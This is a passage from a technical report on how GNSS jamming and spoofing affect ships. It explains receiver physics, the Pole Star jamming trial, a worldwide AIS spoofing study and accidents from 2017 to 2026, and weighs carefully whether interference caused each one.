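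An advantage of STPA is that analysts can use it without knowing how a controller works inside. They can require that the ship never turn towards a vessel closer than 500 metres, whether the controller uses a formula or a neural network. Loss scenarios attribute an unsafe command to a wrong picture of the surroundings or a faulty decision rule. They are harder to write because analysts may be unable to separate these two causes in a learned planner that goes directly from sensor data to rudder commands.

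The attack catalogues cover part of what is missing. ATLAS includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model, and iTrust, SUTD applies both to onboard weather prediction. But a catalogue of attacks does not include the mistakes a learned component makes when nobody is attacking it.

Detection may be the most serious problem. The checks inside a system catch values that are missing, late or out of range, but a learned component can produce a wrong answer that arrives on time and within range. Kvinnesland and colleagues note that a supervising program able to catch every such error may have to be as advanced as the software it monitors and work on a different principle. A simpler supervisor is sometimes enough if it has its own sensors and monitors the result, just as an emergency shutdown system monitors the pressure in a tank rather than the controller. On a ship, such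 a supervisor could monitor the distance to the nearest radar echo.

An engineer can work out the effect of a 200-metre position offset on a conventional controller by reading its formula, then enter that effect in the failure table. If the ship uses a learned planner instead, someone has to feed it the false position in a simulator and record what it does.

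## What jamming and spoofing do to satellite navigation on a ship

The way a GNSS receiver calculates its position affects how far a false position is from the true one and whether an alarm accompanies it. It also explains why very weak interference can disrupt the calculation.

### From signal delays to a position

Every GNSS satellite broadcasts a coded signal that carries its orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive, typically around 70 milliseconds, and multiplies this delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a small timing error matters. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but a ship's receiver has a cheap quartz clock, whose error lengthens or shortens every distance by the same amount. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as one more unknown:

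ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + c·b + εᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ the satellite's position, x the receiver's position, c the speed of light, b the receiver's clock error and εᵢ the sum of all other errors. The three coordinates of x and the clock error b make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Solving for b also gives the receiver the time. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011) gives the normal accuracy of GPS as 5 to 10 metres in position and one microsecond in time.

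MSOE's *GPS Operation*, American university lecture slides, lists typical errors for each satellite: 5.0 metres from the ionosphere (the electrically charged upper atmosphere), 2.5 from orbit data, 1.5 from the satellite clock, 0.6 from reflected signals, 0.5 from the lower atmosphere and 0.3 from receiver noise. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 5.8 metres.

The effect of this error on the calculated position depends on where the satellites are in the sky. If they are close together, a small error in distance becomes a large error in position. Receivers express this effect as a factor called the horizontal dilution of precision (HDOP). INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from the tanker owners' association, gives 2 as the highest HDOP to expect on the open ocean and recommends an alarm above 5 or 6. With an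 error of 5.8 metres per satellite, an HDOP of 2 gives a position error of about 12 metres, and an HDOP of 6 gives about 35 metres.

### A signal weaker than the noise

A GNSS signal may reach the ground with a power of only 10⁻¹⁶ watts, according to the Royal Academy. This equals −160 dBW (decibels relative to one watt), where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Heat alone produces radio noise in any receiver. *Signal Design Impacts on GNSS and LEO-PNT L1 Band Acquisition Complexity* (2026) puts this noise at −204 dBW per hertz of bandwidth. Across the roughly 2 megahertz that the basic civilian GPS signal occupies, the noise adds up to −141 dBW, about 80 times the power of the signal.

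The receiver can still find the signal because it stores a copy of each satellite's code, a fixed sequence of 1,023 steps that repeats every millisecond. It slides the copy along the incoming mixture of signal and noise, multiplies the two at each position and adds up the results. When the copy lines up with the signal, the signal adds up while most of the noise cancels out. After 20 milliseconds, the signal is about 500 times as strong as the remaining noise, and the shift that lined up the copy gives the delay.

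Reception is usually measured by the signal-to-noise density, C/N₀, which is the signal power divided by the noise power in one hertz of bandwidth. The figures above give −160 − (−204) = 44 dB-Hz. Interference adds its own density, I, to the noise, which lowers the ratio to C/(N₀ + I).

Interference as strong as the thermal noise lowers the carrier-to-noise-density ratio (C/N₀) by 3 decibels, from 44 to 41 dB-Hz. Interference seven times as strong as the thermal noise lowers it to 35, which Tsintsadze, Manoharan and colleagues (2025) treat as the lowest generally acceptable value in *EMC Limit Level Guidelines for In-System Interference with GPS Receivers*. At 49 times the thermal noise, the ratio falls to 27. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 27 as their baseline for a healthy signal in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* because no standard minimum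 exists. Even at that level, the interference across the 2-megahertz band totals less than a trillionth of a watt at the antenna. Interference can also come from sources other than jammers. Tsintsadze and colleagues lowered a receiver's C/N₀ by feeding it electrical noise from a video cable and from a power supply.

### How a fix worsens before it disappears

As C/N₀ falls, the peak that marks the delay becomes harder to locate, and the measured distances begin to jitter. Satellites near the horizon usually drop out first because their signals are weakest. The remaining satellites cover less of the sky, so HDOP rises while the distance measurements are also getting less accurate. When too few satellites remain, the receiver stops calculating fixes, though some models keep repeating or extrapolating the last one for a while.

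In *JaGNet*, Kesić, Blatnik and colleagues (2025) exposed a low-cost commercial receiver to three kinds of jamming at six power levels. Strong jamming stopped the receiver from calculating a position. Moderate jamming shifted the position by up to several metres while the receiver still marked it as valid. The receiver's own interference monitor flagged only about two-thirds of the jammed ten-second periods, and less than 7 percent of those with wideband jamming.

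A receiver's integrity check looks for a few bad satellites among many good ones. It calculates positions from different sets of satellites and warns if they disagree. Jamming degrades all the signals in a band together, leaving no majority of good signals to reveal the bad ones. Kesić and colleagues were considering trains and buses. A position error of a few metres rarely endangers a ship at sea, although it might when the ship is coming alongside a quay.

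### Six kinds of failure

The failures below differ in what appears on the bridge, which is usually the only evidence the crew or the navigation software has. The same cause can produce several of these failures, depending on its strength.

| Failure | What appears on the bridge | Possible causes | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | Alarm and no position | Strong jamming; broken antenna cable; severe solar storm | Position unknown |
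| Intermittent fix | Gaps in the track | Jamming at the edge of its range; corroded connector; cliffs or cranes that block satellites | Seconds to minutes |
| Noisy fix | Position wanders around the true one | Moderate jamming; reflections; solar storm | Metres, in bad cases hundreds of metres |
| Plausible false fix | Smooth track in the wrong place | GNSS spoofing; jamming slightly too weak to end the fix; wrong antenna height in the settings | Metres to kilometres |
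| Impossible jump | Ship on land, or moving at 100 knots | GNSS spoofing; jamming slightly too weak to end the fix | Kilometres |
| Wrong time | Clock disagrees with other clocks; position may be correct | GNSS spoofing; rebroadcast satellite signals | Depends on the false signal |

Solar storms increase the number of charged particles in the ionosphere, which delays satellite signals by more than the receiver's standard correction allows for. The particles can also make the signal fluctuate so strongly that the receiver loses it. These effects are worst near the equator and at high latitudes, and peak roughly every 11 years with solar activity.

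Reflections usually cause errors of metres. A signal that bounces off a crane or a cliff travels farther than the direct one, so the satellite appears farther away. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) contrast these errors with the kilometres by which spoofing can displace a ship. They also allow for harmless errors of hundreds of metres in AIS positions, from coastal reflections, timing faults and solar storms, so it is hard to identify the cause of a 300-metre error from its size alone.

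Equipment on the ship itself can also disrupt satellite navigation. INTERTANKO warns that a 25-watt satellite telephone transmitting near a poorly designed GNSS receiver will at least block its reception and may destroy its input stage. Poorly designed television antennas can also radiate in the GNSS band. A wrong antenna height in the settings shifts the calculated position when a receiver works with only three satellites, because the receiver then uses that height in place of the fourth measurement.

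A receiver with too few satellites in view can fail in a way that looks like a healthy fix. Grant, Williams and colleagues, in *Availability and Safety*, describe a simulation in which a ship off Belfast had fewer than four GPS satellites in view for several minutes. The marine receiver appeared to freeze its position for up to ten minutes, during which a ship at 12 knots covers 2 nautical miles. The simulation assumed a depleted constellation of 21 satellites. Receivers that combine GPS with Galileo, GLONASS or BeiDou now have many more available, but a steep coast can still hide most of them.

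Spoofing differs from all of these because the counterfeit signals can be strong, clean and consistent with one another. Kriezis and colleagues point out that a spoofer can also keep C/N₀ at its normal level. The integrity check then passes because every set of satellites gives the same false position. The ship gets a plausible false fix if that position is close to the true one or moves away from it gradually, and an impossible jump if it is, for example, at an airport 50 kilometres inland.

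If every signal is delayed by the same extra amount, only b, the clock error, changes in the equation for the fix, so the time is wrong but the position is still right. Unequal delays also change the position, x. Rebroadcasting genuine satellite signals, called meaconing, can falsify both time and position. A receiver that picks up the rebroadcast calculates the position of the antenna that first collected the signals, and a slightly late time. This can happen by accident, since some aircraft hangars have repeaters for indoor testing, and INTERTANKO notes that an overpowered repeater would send out a false position.

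### The *Pole Star* trial

The classic GPS jamming experiment on a working ship took place in April 2008 off Flamborough Head, on England's east coast. The General Lighthouse Authorities, the three bodies that run the lights and buoys around Britain and Ireland, wanted to know how losing GPS would affect ships and the authorities' own services. *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* (Grant, Williams and colleagues, 2009) reports the results.

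A defence laboratory set up a jammer of about 1.5 watts on the headland. The lighthouse tender *Pole Star* sailed back and forth between two waypoints on either side of the jammed area, each far enough outside it for the receivers to recover. The ship made the same passage with the jammer off for comparison. The crew stayed on course by using radar to keep a fixed distance from a landmark. The researchers took the ship's true position from eLoran, a system of powerful long-wave transmitters on land. On runs without jamming, eLoran agreed with corrected GPS to within 8.1 metres 95 percent of the time.

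The ship carried its normal equipment and three extra receivers, two ordinary marine models and a more expensive one made for surveyors. The team also spent one day ashore jamming a station that broadcasts GPS corrections and a set of navigation lights that use GPS time to flash together.

| Equipment | What happened | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's own GPS receivers | Position wandered and speed rose above the ship's maximum; then the output stopped | Alarm on loss of GPS |
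| Two additional marine receivers | Positions up to 22 km away, many at more than 100 knots | None: the receivers marked the data as valid |
| Additional survey receiver | Gave no position | Output stopped |
| Electronic chart | Symbol wandered, then the picture stood still | None among the alarms that the researchers list |
| AIS | Broadcast wrong positions, then could not calculate its own position or the range and bearing of other ships | Alarm on loss of GPS |
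| Dynamic positioning, gyro calibration and distress radio | Lost their GPS input | Alarms |
| Correction station ashore | Lost every usable satellite | Alarm |
| Synchronised lights ashore | Stayed in step for over an hour; flashed out of step if switched on during jamming | None beyond the flashing itself |

At worst in the jamming trial, the receivers placed the ship on land, 22 kilometres from its true position, and reported a speed of more than 100 knots when it was moving at 10. The highest speed recorded was over 5,000 knots. These false readings appeared as the ship entered and left the jammed area, where the jamming signal was about as strong as the satellite signals. Once the ship was well inside the area, the receivers gave no readings.

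There were more false positions when the *Pole Star* sailed north, with its superstructure between the jammer and the antennas. Grant and colleagues think the steel weakened the jamming signal, so that it competed with the satellite signals for longer. Weaker jamming may therefore be more dangerous than strong jamming. INTERTANKO repeats a popular saying that jamming makes a receiver "die" and spoofing makes it "lie", but adds that this is not technically correct. On the *Pole Star*, jamming also produced false positions. The survey receiver stopped giving positions under the same jamming, which shows that the false output depended on receiver design.

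Alarms sounded on the bridge over about ten minutes. The crew had been expecting them and could identify and silence each one, but some became so frustrated with the frozen chart that they switched the monitor off. The AIS of the *Dutch Progress*, a nearby cargo ship that was not part of the experiment, placed her on land a few seconds after showing her at sea.

The authorities later repeated the exercise off Newcastle on another of their ships, the *Galatea*, with the jammer on board. Sudden strong jamming ended the position fix and set off the alarms. When the team raised the power slowly, some errors were again absurd, but others were small and believable, with the reported position wandering near the true one. The ship's electronic chart kept tracking using the gyrocompass, and its AIS never broadcast a false position. Grant and colleagues conclude that the effect of jamming depends on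 the model, installation and settings of each ship's equipment.

Trials on two ships with equipment from before 2012 can't show how often modern receivers fail in these ways. But the basic weakness is still common. The jammer in the *Pole Star* trial covered only L1, the main civilian GPS frequency, and INTERTANKO writes that most receivers still use a single frequency. Neither trial put the ship under automatic track control, so the most important question for an autonomous ship is still open: how an integrated bridge reacts with the autopilot engaged. *The Impact of GPS Jamming on the Safety of Navigation* (Basker, Grant and colleagues, slides from September 2008) calls that reaction unclear and "potentially extremely hazardous".

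### From the receiver to the rest of the bridge

The next table shows how each failure affects the equipment that uses the position fix. It combines the trial results with how such equipment normally works, so a particular ship may behave differently.

| Failure | Chart | AIS broadcast | Radar overlay | Autopilot on a track | Clock | Distress radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | Freezes, or continues by dead reckoning | No valid position | Echoes remain; chart and AIS symbols go astray | Stops following the track; may hold a heading | Runs on by itself | Alarm; alert has an old position or none |
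| Intermittent fix | Gaps and small jumps | Updates come and go | Symbols freeze, then jump | May switch repeatedly between modes | Little effect | Position may be old |
| Noisy fix | Symbol wanders | Course and speed look erratic | Symbols shake against the echoes | Needless rudder movements | Little effect | Position roughly right |
| Plausible false fix | Ship in the wrong water | Wrong position, normal appearance | Charted coast and echoes do not line up | Ship leaves her line | May be right | Alert sends rescuers to the wrong place |
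| Impossible jump | Ship on land | Ship appears to race or leap | AIS symbol far from the echo | Alarm, or a large turn | May jump as well | Alert has an absurd position |
| Wrong time | Log entries with wrong times | May transmit out of turn | AIS and radar data from different moments | Little direct effect | Wrong | Wrong time in the alert |

Radar detects objects without satellites, but much of the other information on a modern radar display depends on them. Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert* (2016) describes several ships that lost GPS on leaving a port. Their radars lost speed-over-ground data and collision-avoidance functions, and the crews navigated by the basic radar picture, the magnetic compass and landmarks until GPS returned about 6 nautical miles later.

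A ship can lose its heading along with its position. On a large ship with a gyrocompass, GNSS supplies only small corrections, but many smaller vessels instead have a satellite compass, which works out the heading from several GNSS antennas. In a gCaptain forum discussion of the Royal Institute of Navigation's *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, one mariner recalls that when such a compass drops out in a narrow passage, every device sounds an alarm, the autopilot stops and the radar picture starts to rotate. The ship then also loses heading control, the natural fallback when track control stops.

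The effects of a wrong GNSS time are less visible. AIS transmitters share two radio channels by taking turns in very short time slots, and they normally get the time from GNSS. They can synchronise with a shore station instead, but a ship that follows a false clock may transmit in slots that other ships are using. Time errors also affect the software that matches AIS reports with radar echoes. A ship at 12 knots moves 370 metres in a minute, so an AIS report with a time stamp one minute out will place the ship 370 metres from its radar echo.

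The distress radio has a function called digital selective calling, which sends the ship's identity and position at the press of a button. The *Pole Star*'s unit sounded an alarm when it lost GPS. The researchers could not send a test distress alert, so they could not tell whether the unit would have transmitted a false position.

More recent evidence comes from a Royal Institute of Navigation survey of 271 people, mostly captains and deck officers. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* gives the share who reported effects on each system:

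| System | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | 85% |
| AIS | 75% |
| Electronic chart | 70% |
| Radar | 51% |
| Distress and safety system | 35% |
| Satellite communications | 33% |
| Voice radio | 29% |

The figure for the distress and safety system includes the 11 percent of respondents who had seen it show a wrong time. These figures show how many people had noticed a fault, not how likely a system is to fail on any one occasion. Also, 61 percent of the respondents worked on tankers. The radio figures are still surprising, because a radio can transmit speech without a position. The institute blames needless connections to GNSS. Its statement, reprinted in the RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), lists radar, radios, speed logs and ship's clocks among the devices that depend on GNSS data, although many do not need it for their main function.

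Receivers do not always recover on their own when the signals return. According to Shipping Telegraph, they needed a manual adjustment or a restart in 20 percent of cases before they fully recovered. On a ship with nobody aboard, this would have to be done by software or by a remote operator using a satellite link that may also have failed.

### Dead reckoning after the fix is lost

When GNSS fails and no landmarks are in range, a ship can estimate its position by dead reckoning. The software starts from the last good fix and adds the distance and direction travelled since then, measured by the speed log and compass.

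Suppose a ship loses its satellite fix in deep water and continues at 12 knots for one hour. Its speed log is off by 1 percent, its compass is off by half a degree, and an unmeasured current of 1 knot carries it along.

| Source of error | Calculation | Error after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Log, 1% | 12 × 0.01 | 0.12 nautical miles (about 220 m) |
| Heading, 0.5° | 12 × sin 0.5° | 0.10 nautical miles (about 190 m) |
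| Current, 1 knot | 1 × 1 | 1.0 nautical mile (1,852 m) |

The log error lies along the track and the heading error across it, so together they come to √(0.12² + 0.10²), or about 0.16 nautical miles. The current alone would put the ship a full mile from its estimated position, about six times as far. With the same instruments, but with the current known to within 0.2 knots, the typical error would fall to about 0.26 miles.

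One contributor to the gCaptain discussion recalls that a gyrocompass without its GNSS corrections is typically less than 2 degrees out. At 12 knots, a 2-degree error puts the ship 0.42 nautical miles off track after an hour, which is still less than the drift caused by the current in the example. INTERTANKO expects an inertial unit without outside correction to drift by up to a mile an hour, as much as that current would carry the ship.

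Before it loses GNSS, the ship can estimate the current by subtracting its velocity through the water from its velocity over the ground. Software can then keep using that estimate until the tide turns or the ship reaches an area with a different current. Where the seabed is close enough for the log to measure speed over the ground, the reading already includes the effect of the current.

The starting position and the estimate of the water current must both come from before the interference began. If the software uses the last fix marked valid, it may start from one like the *Pole Star*'s, which was 22 kilometres from the true position. Even an accurate log and compass will not correct that error.

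If the starting position is accurate, current is the largest source of error in dead reckoning, and the size of the error depends on the place. INTERTANKO advises crews never to rely on dead reckoning in coastal or confined waters. Basker and colleagues cite a tidal current of 16 knots in the Pentland Firth, between the Scottish mainland and Orkney. An unmeasured current of that speed would carry a ship a mile from its estimated position in less than four minutes.

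## Satellite navigation failures at sea, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017, a ship off Novorossiysk, on Russia's Black Sea coast, reported that its GPS placed it at an airport. Other ships in the area appeared at the same airport on AIS. The US Maritime Administration issued an alert. The RNT Foundation (RNTF), an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, publicised the spoofing that September, according to its *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). The reports mention no accident, and a crew would easily recognise a position at an airport as false.

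A single ship that appears in such a place may have a broken receiver. When many ships appear there together, the cause must lie outside them, and anyone with an archive of AIS messages can look for this pattern. Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the first worldwide search of this kind in September 2026. They used AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their main supplier was Spire Global, which collects AIS messages by satellite.

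### How the Georgia Tech study finds spoofing

The first stage examines each ship separately. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, predicts the ship's next position on the assumption that it keeps its course and speed, and then corrects itself with the next AIS report. The software flags a report for any of three reasons:

- the position is more than 5 kilometres from the predicted one
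- the ship's speed exceeds 60 knots
- the position is on land, outside a 1-kilometre coastal margin

Container ships usually travel at 19 to 25 knots and the fastest patrol boats at about 45, so 60 knots leaves a wide margin. The filter restarts after any gap of more than seven minutes. A ship at 15 knots covers 3.2 kilometres in that time, so it would stay within the 5-kilometre limit even if it stopped immediately.

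An episode starts when at least 70 percent of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window are abnormal and ends after two hours without an abnormal report.

The second stage looks for ships with the same problem. The software draws a line from the last normal position before each episode to the first normal position after it. It marks a point wherever lines from different ships cross, then groups points that lie close together, requiring at least five within 50 kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues chose 50 kilometres because a transmitter near sea level can reach a ship's antenna at about that distance. This stage excludes ships whose episodes never coincide with another ship's, which removes broken transmitters and ships that falsify their own AIS position.

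The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, totaling 31,328 hours. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. Just over half of the affected vessels had only one episode, while 8 percent had 20 or more. The episodes formed 31 hotspots, which the researchers graded by strength of evidence. "Corroborated" hotspots have false tracks with a distinctive shape and are supported by outside reports. "Newly identified" hotspots have distinctive tracks but no outside reports, and "suggestive" ones have neither.

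| Region | Hotspots | Evidence | False tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea | 4 | Corroborated | Mostly circles |
| East Asian seas, from the Yellow Sea to the Gulf of Thailand | 6 | Corroborated | Circles and straight lines |
| Red Sea near Port Sudan | 1 | Corroborated | Parallel straight lines |
| Off Gaza | 1 | Corroborated | Ships jump to an airport in Jordan |
| Strait of Hormuz | 1 | Corroborated | Straight lines |
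| Baltic and North Sea | 5 | Newly identified | Mixed |
| Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands | 3 | Newly identified | Straight lines |
| Caspian Sea | 1 | Newly identified | Circles |
| Rivers in China and Russia | 7 | Suggestive | Circles and straight lines |
| Celtic Sea and Adriatic | 2 | Suggestive | Irregular jumps |

The study found strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 hotspots, counting both corroborated and newly identified ones. The Black Sea was still the worst area, more than seven years after the Novorossiysk report. Spoofing affected between 902 and 2,297 vessels there, depending on how strictly they are counted, including a cruise ship whose AIS track circled off Sochi. Off Gaza, peaks in spoofing coincided with escalations in the fighting, so the ships were probably receiving signals meant for drones or missiles.

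### How far to trust the 31 hotspots

Nobody had independently recorded where these ships really were, so Raymaker and colleagues checked their results indirectly by running the method on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1 percent of vessels in the median port and 0.8 percent in the worst, Hamburg, where several ships were using one identity number. Including Hong Kong weakens this check, because the centre of one corroborated hotspot is only about 30 kilometres to its west.

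Other checks are more convincing. The ships in a typical hotspot came from 30 flag states, so they are unlikely to have conspired to falsify their positions. Changing the 5-kilometre limit to any value from 2 to 10 kilometres left all 31 hotspots in place, but raising the 70 percent threshold to 90 percent left only 17. The Gulf of Mexico event also appeared in public American data, and a hotspot near Copenhagen appeared in public Danish data.

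The counts of affected ships vary much more with the detection rules than the map of hotspots does. At its peak, the Gulf of Mexico event involved 13 vessels under the strict rules and 1,196 if a single abnormal report was enough to count a ship. The study calls all its hotspots persistent, but it classes nine as isolated, each with one dominant burst of less than three days.

Raymaker and colleagues' reason for excluding jamming as a cause is open to objection. They argue that jamming produces gaps in the data and no coherent false tracks, but in the *Pole Star* trial jamming alone produced false positions and speeds well beyond their study's limits. Although jamming is a poor explanation for dozens of ships on the same circle, it is a better one for the five hotspots with irregular jumps. Three of those hotspots count towards the 22, including one centred on the coast of Kaliningrad, a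 Russian exclave on the Baltic.

The method also misses a good deal by design:

- jamming that simply silences a ship's AIS or removes its position
- false positions less than 5 kilometres from the prediction
- bursts too short to fill most of a 30-minute window
- interference that affects only one ship

The filter can also miss a slow drift, because it corrects itself with every report and follows the false track. For these reasons the researchers call their figures a lower bound. False alarms, however, would inflate the count. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2027 security conference noted that its rates of false alarms and missed cases can't be determined without known true positions.

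The cases missing from this map may matter more for a ship's safety than the recorded ones. A crew or a program can reject a position that puts the ship on land, but a small, believable offset is harder to notice and would never appear on the map.

### Three accidents and three separate claims

Showing that interference caused an accident requires evidence that it affected that particular ship's equipment, that the crew acted on the false information, and that they would otherwise have avoided the accident. Press reports often blame interference after establishing only that it was present.

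| Accident | Interference present? | Ship's equipment affected? | Cause of the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marco Polo*, Baltic, 22 October 2023 | Investigators found a receiver fault instead | Yes, by the fault | Official finding: poor procedures after GPS was lost |
| *MSC Antonia*, Red Sea, 10 May 2025 | Yes | Yes, judging by AIS | Tracking companies blame interference; owner silent |
| *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, Gulf of Oman, 17 June 2025 | Yes | Yes for *Front Eagle*, judging by AIS | Owner says navigational error; others blame interference |

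Of the three cases, only the *Marco Polo* has a full official reconstruction. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the 150-metre ferry was sailing by night from Trelleborg to Karlshamn with 75 people aboard. At 02:00, as one officer was handing over the watch to another, a fault in one GPS receiver cut off the position signal to the bridge equipment. Alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them all but took no further action, although they could have selected a second, working receiver with a switch at the chart table.

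The electronic chart switched to dead reckoning, using an assumed drift of two degrees to starboard when the ferry was actually drifting two or three degrees to port. At 17 knots, an error of five degrees adds up to about 3 nautical miles in two hours. The ferry passed the island of Hanö on the wrong side while the chart showed the ship on the planned route, and at 05:13 she slid over a shoal. The crew felt strong vibrations for 20 seconds but saw no cause for them on the chart. The master took over, altered course based on the same false position, and ran onto a second shoal eleven minutes later.

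The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority attributes the accident to the ship's inadequate procedures for navigating safely after losing GPS, and says reliance on a single method contributed. The receiver fault started the sequence of events, but the crew had three hours to notice it.

No such reconstruction is available for the *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship that ran aground on its way from Sudan to Jeddah. There is little doubt that there was GPS interference in the area. The day before the grounding, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), which relays warnings to merchant ships, had passed on several reports of GPS disruption in the Red Sea lasting for hours. There is also good evidence that the interference affected the ship. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in its AIS position, including one to a point about 80 kilometres inland.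 Raymaker and colleagues found that the ship's false track followed the same latitude, to five decimal places, as false tracks from January 2025, when at least a dozen ships had their reported positions displaced off Port Sudan. This suggests that the same source was still operating almost four months later.

Reports differ on where the accident happened. Most place it at the Eliza Shoals near Jeddah, but Riviera and Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* place it about 100 nautical miles from the port. Riviera relied on AIS, and the tracking company Pole Star Global attributes AIS positions farther south to interference, so the second location may be false.

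The evidence on the cause is weaker. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that three days after the grounding, Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking analysis, considered spoofing the likely cause. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) was published two days later. Despite that headline, Pole Star's Steve Bomgardner concludes in the quoted passages only that the ship's AIS was subject to interference that gave the crew a false picture. He calls the interference jamming but describes counterfeit signals, which is spoofing. His finding does not establish what the crew saw, whether they believed it, or why radar and the echo sounder did not keep them off the shoal. A position 80 kilometres inland should have made them suspicious. Shipwreck Log reported that the cause was under investigation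 and that the owners had not commented.

Five weeks later, just after midnight, the 1,100-foot tanker *Front Eagle* turned sharply to starboard off the United Arab Emirates and collided with the smaller tanker *Adalynn*. Both caught fire, and the coast guard rescued the *Adalynn*'s crew of 24. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* reports sustained interference with the *Front Eagle*'s position on its way out of the Gulf, including AIS positions that put the ship in Iran. The *Front Eagle*'s owner, Frontline, and the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval information service for merchant ships, both blamed "navigational error" and said the collision was not security related.

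*GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding*, published by Inside GNSS, describes the role of interference as still undetermined but states in the same sentence that interference "unquestionably played a role". According to the article, an autopilot following a GNSS track might have turned the ship in response to a false position, or the two crews might have altered course to avoid each other and collided as a result. AIS plots show the ships turning towards each other, but the plots come from the same data that had placed one of them in Iran.

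The official account and the interference account could both be true, since a false position can lead a crew to make a navigational error. Frontline had an interest in keeping the incident from being linked to war or sabotage, while Windward sells detection of such interference. Without data from the ships' recorders, it is impossible to say which account is closer to the truth.

Repeated claims that spoofing caused the tankers' collision have since made the evidence look stronger than it is. The caption of RNTF's *Governments Start Asking Shipping The Uncomfortable Questions On GNSS Spoofing* (2026) states this as fact. RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026) says that interference has caused collisions, fires and groundings, and links to the Inside GNSS article, which had left the question open.

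A fourth accident is the grounding of the *Meghna Princess* in December 2024, which GeoGarage (2026) lists among those linked to interference. According to AllMind's *Russia ‘putting all ships at risk’ by jamming navigation systems*, a machine-written news summary, Britain and 12 other coastal states told IMO that Russian interference had contributed to the grounding of a cargo ship. The summary calls the ship the *Princess*, presumably the same vessel. This is a weaker claim than saying that interference caused the grounding, and the summary gives no evidence for either.

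### The Strait of Hormuz in the 2026 war

Interference in the Persian Gulf was routine before the war with Iran began at the end of February 2026. More than a year earlier, Raymaker and colleagues had recorded sustained spoofing there, in a hotspot they labelled "Strait of Hormuz" but which is centred near Abu Dhabi, well inside the Gulf. The war made it far worse. The shipping law firm HFW cites a report of four cases of AIS spoofing in the two weeks before the fighting and "incalculable" numbers once it began. In March, the marine cyber insurer Astaara passed on official reports of a significant increase in jamming and spoofing and urged crews to take extra care.

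The problem persisted in November. On the 17th, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* that jamming was targeting the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques. A week later, the insurer The Swedish Club advised owners against non-essential passages through the strait because of attacks on ships, congestion and persistent interference (Schuler, 2026, *Swedish Club Urges Ships to Avoid Strait of Hormuz*).

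A figure such as 1,000 ships a day is evidence of interference, but it may include both ships that lost their position for a minute and ships that followed a false track, and it is not an accident rate. Accidents are also harder to attribute to interference during a war, because a ship in the strait may be avoiding missiles, drones and crowds of waiting tankers while its GPS is unreliable.

### Long Beach, 29 January 2026

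The best-documented interference happened off Long Beach, California, far from any war. Between 11 p.m. and midnight, seven ships approaching the port radioed its traffic service to report that they had lost GPS. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) compared those reports with AIS data. The AIS positions of at least seven ships jumped, and one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Another ship's AIS signal disappeared for nearly an hour. The affected area was more than 100 miles across and included the lanes that separate inbound from outbound traffic.

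Aircraft also reported problems, and fixed government receivers on land recorded disturbed signal strength on two GPS frequencies. The receiver data are stronger evidence than AIS alone because the receivers measure the signals directly and their true positions are known.

Six days later, the local harbour safety committee recorded in its minutes that a GPS test was the likely cause. Haley and Goward think it was a scheduled test at the Point Mugu military range, but say they cannot be certain from the data. The US Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of such tests, but many mariners may not have read it because interference is so rare in the region. The night was clear, and all the ships reached port safely.

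The Georgia Tech method would probably have missed most of this. The large jumps lasted only a few minutes, too short for the 70 percent rule, and the silent ship sent no false positions for the method to detect.

### The Baltic and North Sea, November 2026

On 9 November, GPS interference affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and the North Sea, including seven on approach to Amsterdam. Dutch air traffic control considered deliberate jamming plausible. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) names Russian naval vessels as the likely source and calls it the first time in memory that jamming had reached so far west of Kaliningrad. Later that month, Martinsen's *140 fly ramt af jamming* (2026) reported 140 affected aircraft and a Russian warship at the centre of a jammed area between Denmark and Britain.

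From 21 to 23 November, interference spread around Stockholm, the island of Gotland, Tallinn and Helsinki, according to Swedish and Finnish press reports cited in BlackSeaNews' *Естонія, Швеція та Фінляндія зіткнулися зі збоями GPS*. Heavy jamming had occurred over the Baltic before, but Andersen's *Usædvanligt syn* (2026) describes its extent over Stockholm as unusual. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) quotes an analyst who suspects a ship with its tracker switched off, and a Danish naval officer who points mostly to Russia. Russia had denied similar accusations before, according to Coast FM's *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn* (2026).

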